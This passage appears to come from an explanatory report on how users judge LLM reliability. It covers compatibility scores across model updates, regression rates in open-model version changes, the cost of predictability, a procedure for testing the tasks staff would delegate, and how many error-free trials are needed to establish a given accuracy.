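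These figures don't measure how users react to the models. Someone who sees a model decline an easy question may conclude that it is weak, or may trust the answers it does give more than a 5% error rate justifies.

### Updates that keep what users have learned

What the owner has learned about her model applies to the version she tried. Bansal and colleagues measure how much of it survives an update with a *compatibility score*:

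compatibility score = questions that both versions get right ÷ questions that the old version got right

The score is 1 if the new version makes no new errors. If the old version is right on 80 boxes out of 100 and the new one fails on 15 of those 80, the score is 65 ÷ 80, or about 0.81. The score is the same even if the new version gets the other 20 boxes right, which would make it more accurate overall.

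Halfway through their game of 150 boxes, Bansal and colleagues raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players earned more if the new version made no new errors. If it failed where the old version had succeeded, they earned less than they would have without the update, because they had to learn a new pattern.

Updated LLMs also get some questions wrong that earlier versions got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the table, "Lost" is the share of questions the old version got right that the new version got wrong (1 minus the compatibility score).

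| Update | MMLU-Pro: change in accuracy | MMLU-Pro: lost | GSM8K: change in accuracy | GSM8K: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 points | 29% | +3.1 points | 3% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 points | 29% | +4.8 points | 8% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 points | 28% | +12.7 points | 24% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 points | 27% | +9.2 points | 4% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 points | 25% | +35.6 points | 5% |

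Some of the losses on MMLU-Pro must be lucky guesses that the new version didn't repeat. Qwen2.5 got about 42% of the questions right. If it picked at random from ten options on every question it couldn't solve, about one in six of its right answers was lucky. Those lucky answers could account for up to half of the 29%.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) reduced the effect of luck by asking each model version 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, but its success rate reliably rose on 11% of the questions and reliably fell on 10%. Qwen3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen2.5, and its success rate reliably rose on 15% and reliably fell on 13%. Where the success rate changed reliably, it typically shifted by five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen.

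The models also got worse in different subjects. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, while Qwen3 did the opposite. A physics teacher who switched to Llama 3.1 because its average had gone up would have had a worse model for her work. She couldn't have relied on a single test run to catch this, because one run missed 42% of the questions on which Llama had changed. Both studies used small models without extended reasoning, so the rates may be quite different for the leading models of 2026.

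Developers can train a new version of a model to be compatible with the old one. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, trained a small add-on for the new version that imitates the old one wherever the new version would otherwise be wrong. This reduced the number of answers that were right in the old version but wrong in the new one by up to 40%. They also argue that if the new version can't get a question right, it should make the same mistake as the old one, because users may have learned to cope with it.

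Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of three examples, a small set of programming problems, where it recovered 5 of 17 lost answers and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, the old version's mistakes cancelled out or slightly outweighed the gain.

### What predictability costs

A developer who insists on compatibility may have to give up some accuracy. When Bansal and colleagues retrained classifiers with an extra penalty for new errors, a light penalty made them more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but a heavy one made them less accurate.

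The payoffs from their game show when that is worth it. Suppose a player has learned to accept Marvin's label on everything except blue squares, and an update moves all of Marvin's errors to boxes she trusts. These are her earnings per 100 boxes:

| Version | She keeps her old rule | She accepts everything | She knows the new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, 80% right | 320 cents | 0 | 320 cents |
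| New, 85% right | 20 cents | 100 cents | 340 cents |
| New, 98% right | 280 cents | 360 cents | 392 cents |

With the 85% version, she loses nearly everything until she has learned the new pattern, and then earns only 20 cents more than before. She would be better off without the update unless she was going to use it for a long time. With the 98% version, she can ignore patterns, accept every label and still earn more than before.

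Predictability is therefore most useful when a model's accuracy is near or below the user's threshold. When accuracy is far above the threshold, the user no longer needs to know where the model fails. For tasks with a threshold of 99%, few models will be far above it, and errors will be so rare that the user will take a long time to find a pattern in them.

### Which measures have researchers tested on generalisation?

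Testing generalisation requires showing people how a model did on some questions and then finding out how they expect it to do on others. Few of these measures have been tested this way.

| Measure | What researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Simple failure patterns and compatible updates | Players' reliance on an imaginary AI for new boxes, which depended on generalisation |
| "Black box" presentation | People's beliefs about an LLM's success on mathematics problems and their choice of who should answer new ones |
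| Keyword rules | Where people chose to rely on a classifier, but not their beliefs |
| Confidence wording | Trust in the LLM answer that people were reading |
| Declining, and training for compatibility | The models' answers only |

The "black box" experiment comes closest to a test with an LLM, but its effect on how people used the model was clearer than its effect on how they generalised. Researchers could test the other measures with Vafa and colleagues' survey of question pairs. For example, they could show half the respondents the model's answers with confidence wording and the other half the same answers without it. A measure works if the respondents who see it judge more accurately whether the model will answer the second question correctly.

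### Testing the tasks people would choose

Before that research is done, an organisation can apply Vafa and colleagues' framework by finding out which tasks its own staff would use a model for and testing the model on those tasks.

1. **List the tasks.** Draw a random sample of recent work, including jobs that nobody would think of giving to a model, and sort it by kind.
2. **Let staff try the model.** They should choose their own questions and spend as long on it as they normally would before making up their minds.
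3. **Record their beliefs.** Show each person tasks from the sample and ask how likely the model is to do each one acceptably, before anyone sees its answers.
4. **Apply the threshold.** Agree how much harm an error would do, work out the threshold, and mark the tasks for which each person's belief is high enough.
5. **Test the chosen tasks.** Somebody who doesn't know what staff expected should mark the answers. Test some of the rejected tasks too, or the organisation will never find out what it is wrongly keeping from the model.
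6. **Compare.** Work out the net benefit for each model and for doing the work without one.

An organisation with thousands of marked answers could also train a classifier to predict whether the model will succeed on each task, and compare the classifier's predictions with what staff expect.

As a made-up example, suppose a firm tests two models on a sample of 1,000 emails, and a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good.

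| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on all 1,000 emails | 920 | 850 |
| Emails that staff would give it | 900 | 600 |
| Right answers on those emails | 830 | 588 |
| Human-deployed performance | 92% | 98% |
| Net benefit per email | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Model B is more useful to the firm, even though model A is more accurate, because staff can tell which emails B will get wrong and avoid giving it most of them. If errors did less harm, staff would lower their threshold and give both models more emails, and A might well be the more useful one.

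### Why a short trial can't justify a strict threshold

Twenty right answers in twenty tries are weak evidence that a model is very accurate, although staff who have seen them may feel certain of it.

If a model has accuracy p and the tests are independent, the chance of n right answers in a row is pⁿ. To be 95% confident that its accuracy is at least 99%, a tester needs a run so long that a less accurate model would produce it at most 5% of the time:

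0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 299

| Accuracy to establish with 95% confidence | Right answers needed, without an error |
|---|---|
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

If a model answers twenty questions in a row correctly, we can say with 95% confidence only that its accuracy is at least 86%. A model that is right 95% of the time would answer all twenty correctly in more than a third of such tests.

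Strictly, the threshold rule concerns a person's belief that the next answer will be right, which is a slightly different standard, but using it doesn't help much. Suppose a user starts at 70% and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers. After 20 right answers in a row she should believe 90%, and she would need 290 in a row to reach 99%.

A model that is right 99.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of passing a 299-question test that allows no errors. If the tester allows one error, she needs 473 questions to reach the same conclusion.

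The tests must also be independent and resemble the work the model will do. Giving the model the same email 299 times shows only how it handles that email. A firm that wants this assurance separately for each of ten kinds of task needs 2,990 tests, which would take about 100 hours to mark at two minutes per answer. It may have to start again when the model is updated.

Most small firms would do better to make errors less harmful. If the owner reads each reply before sending it, and this cuts the harm of an error from 99 times the value of a right answer to 9 times, the accuracy she needs falls from 99% to 90%. She can then establish that the model is good enough with 29 right answers instead of 299, but she has to keep reading the replies.
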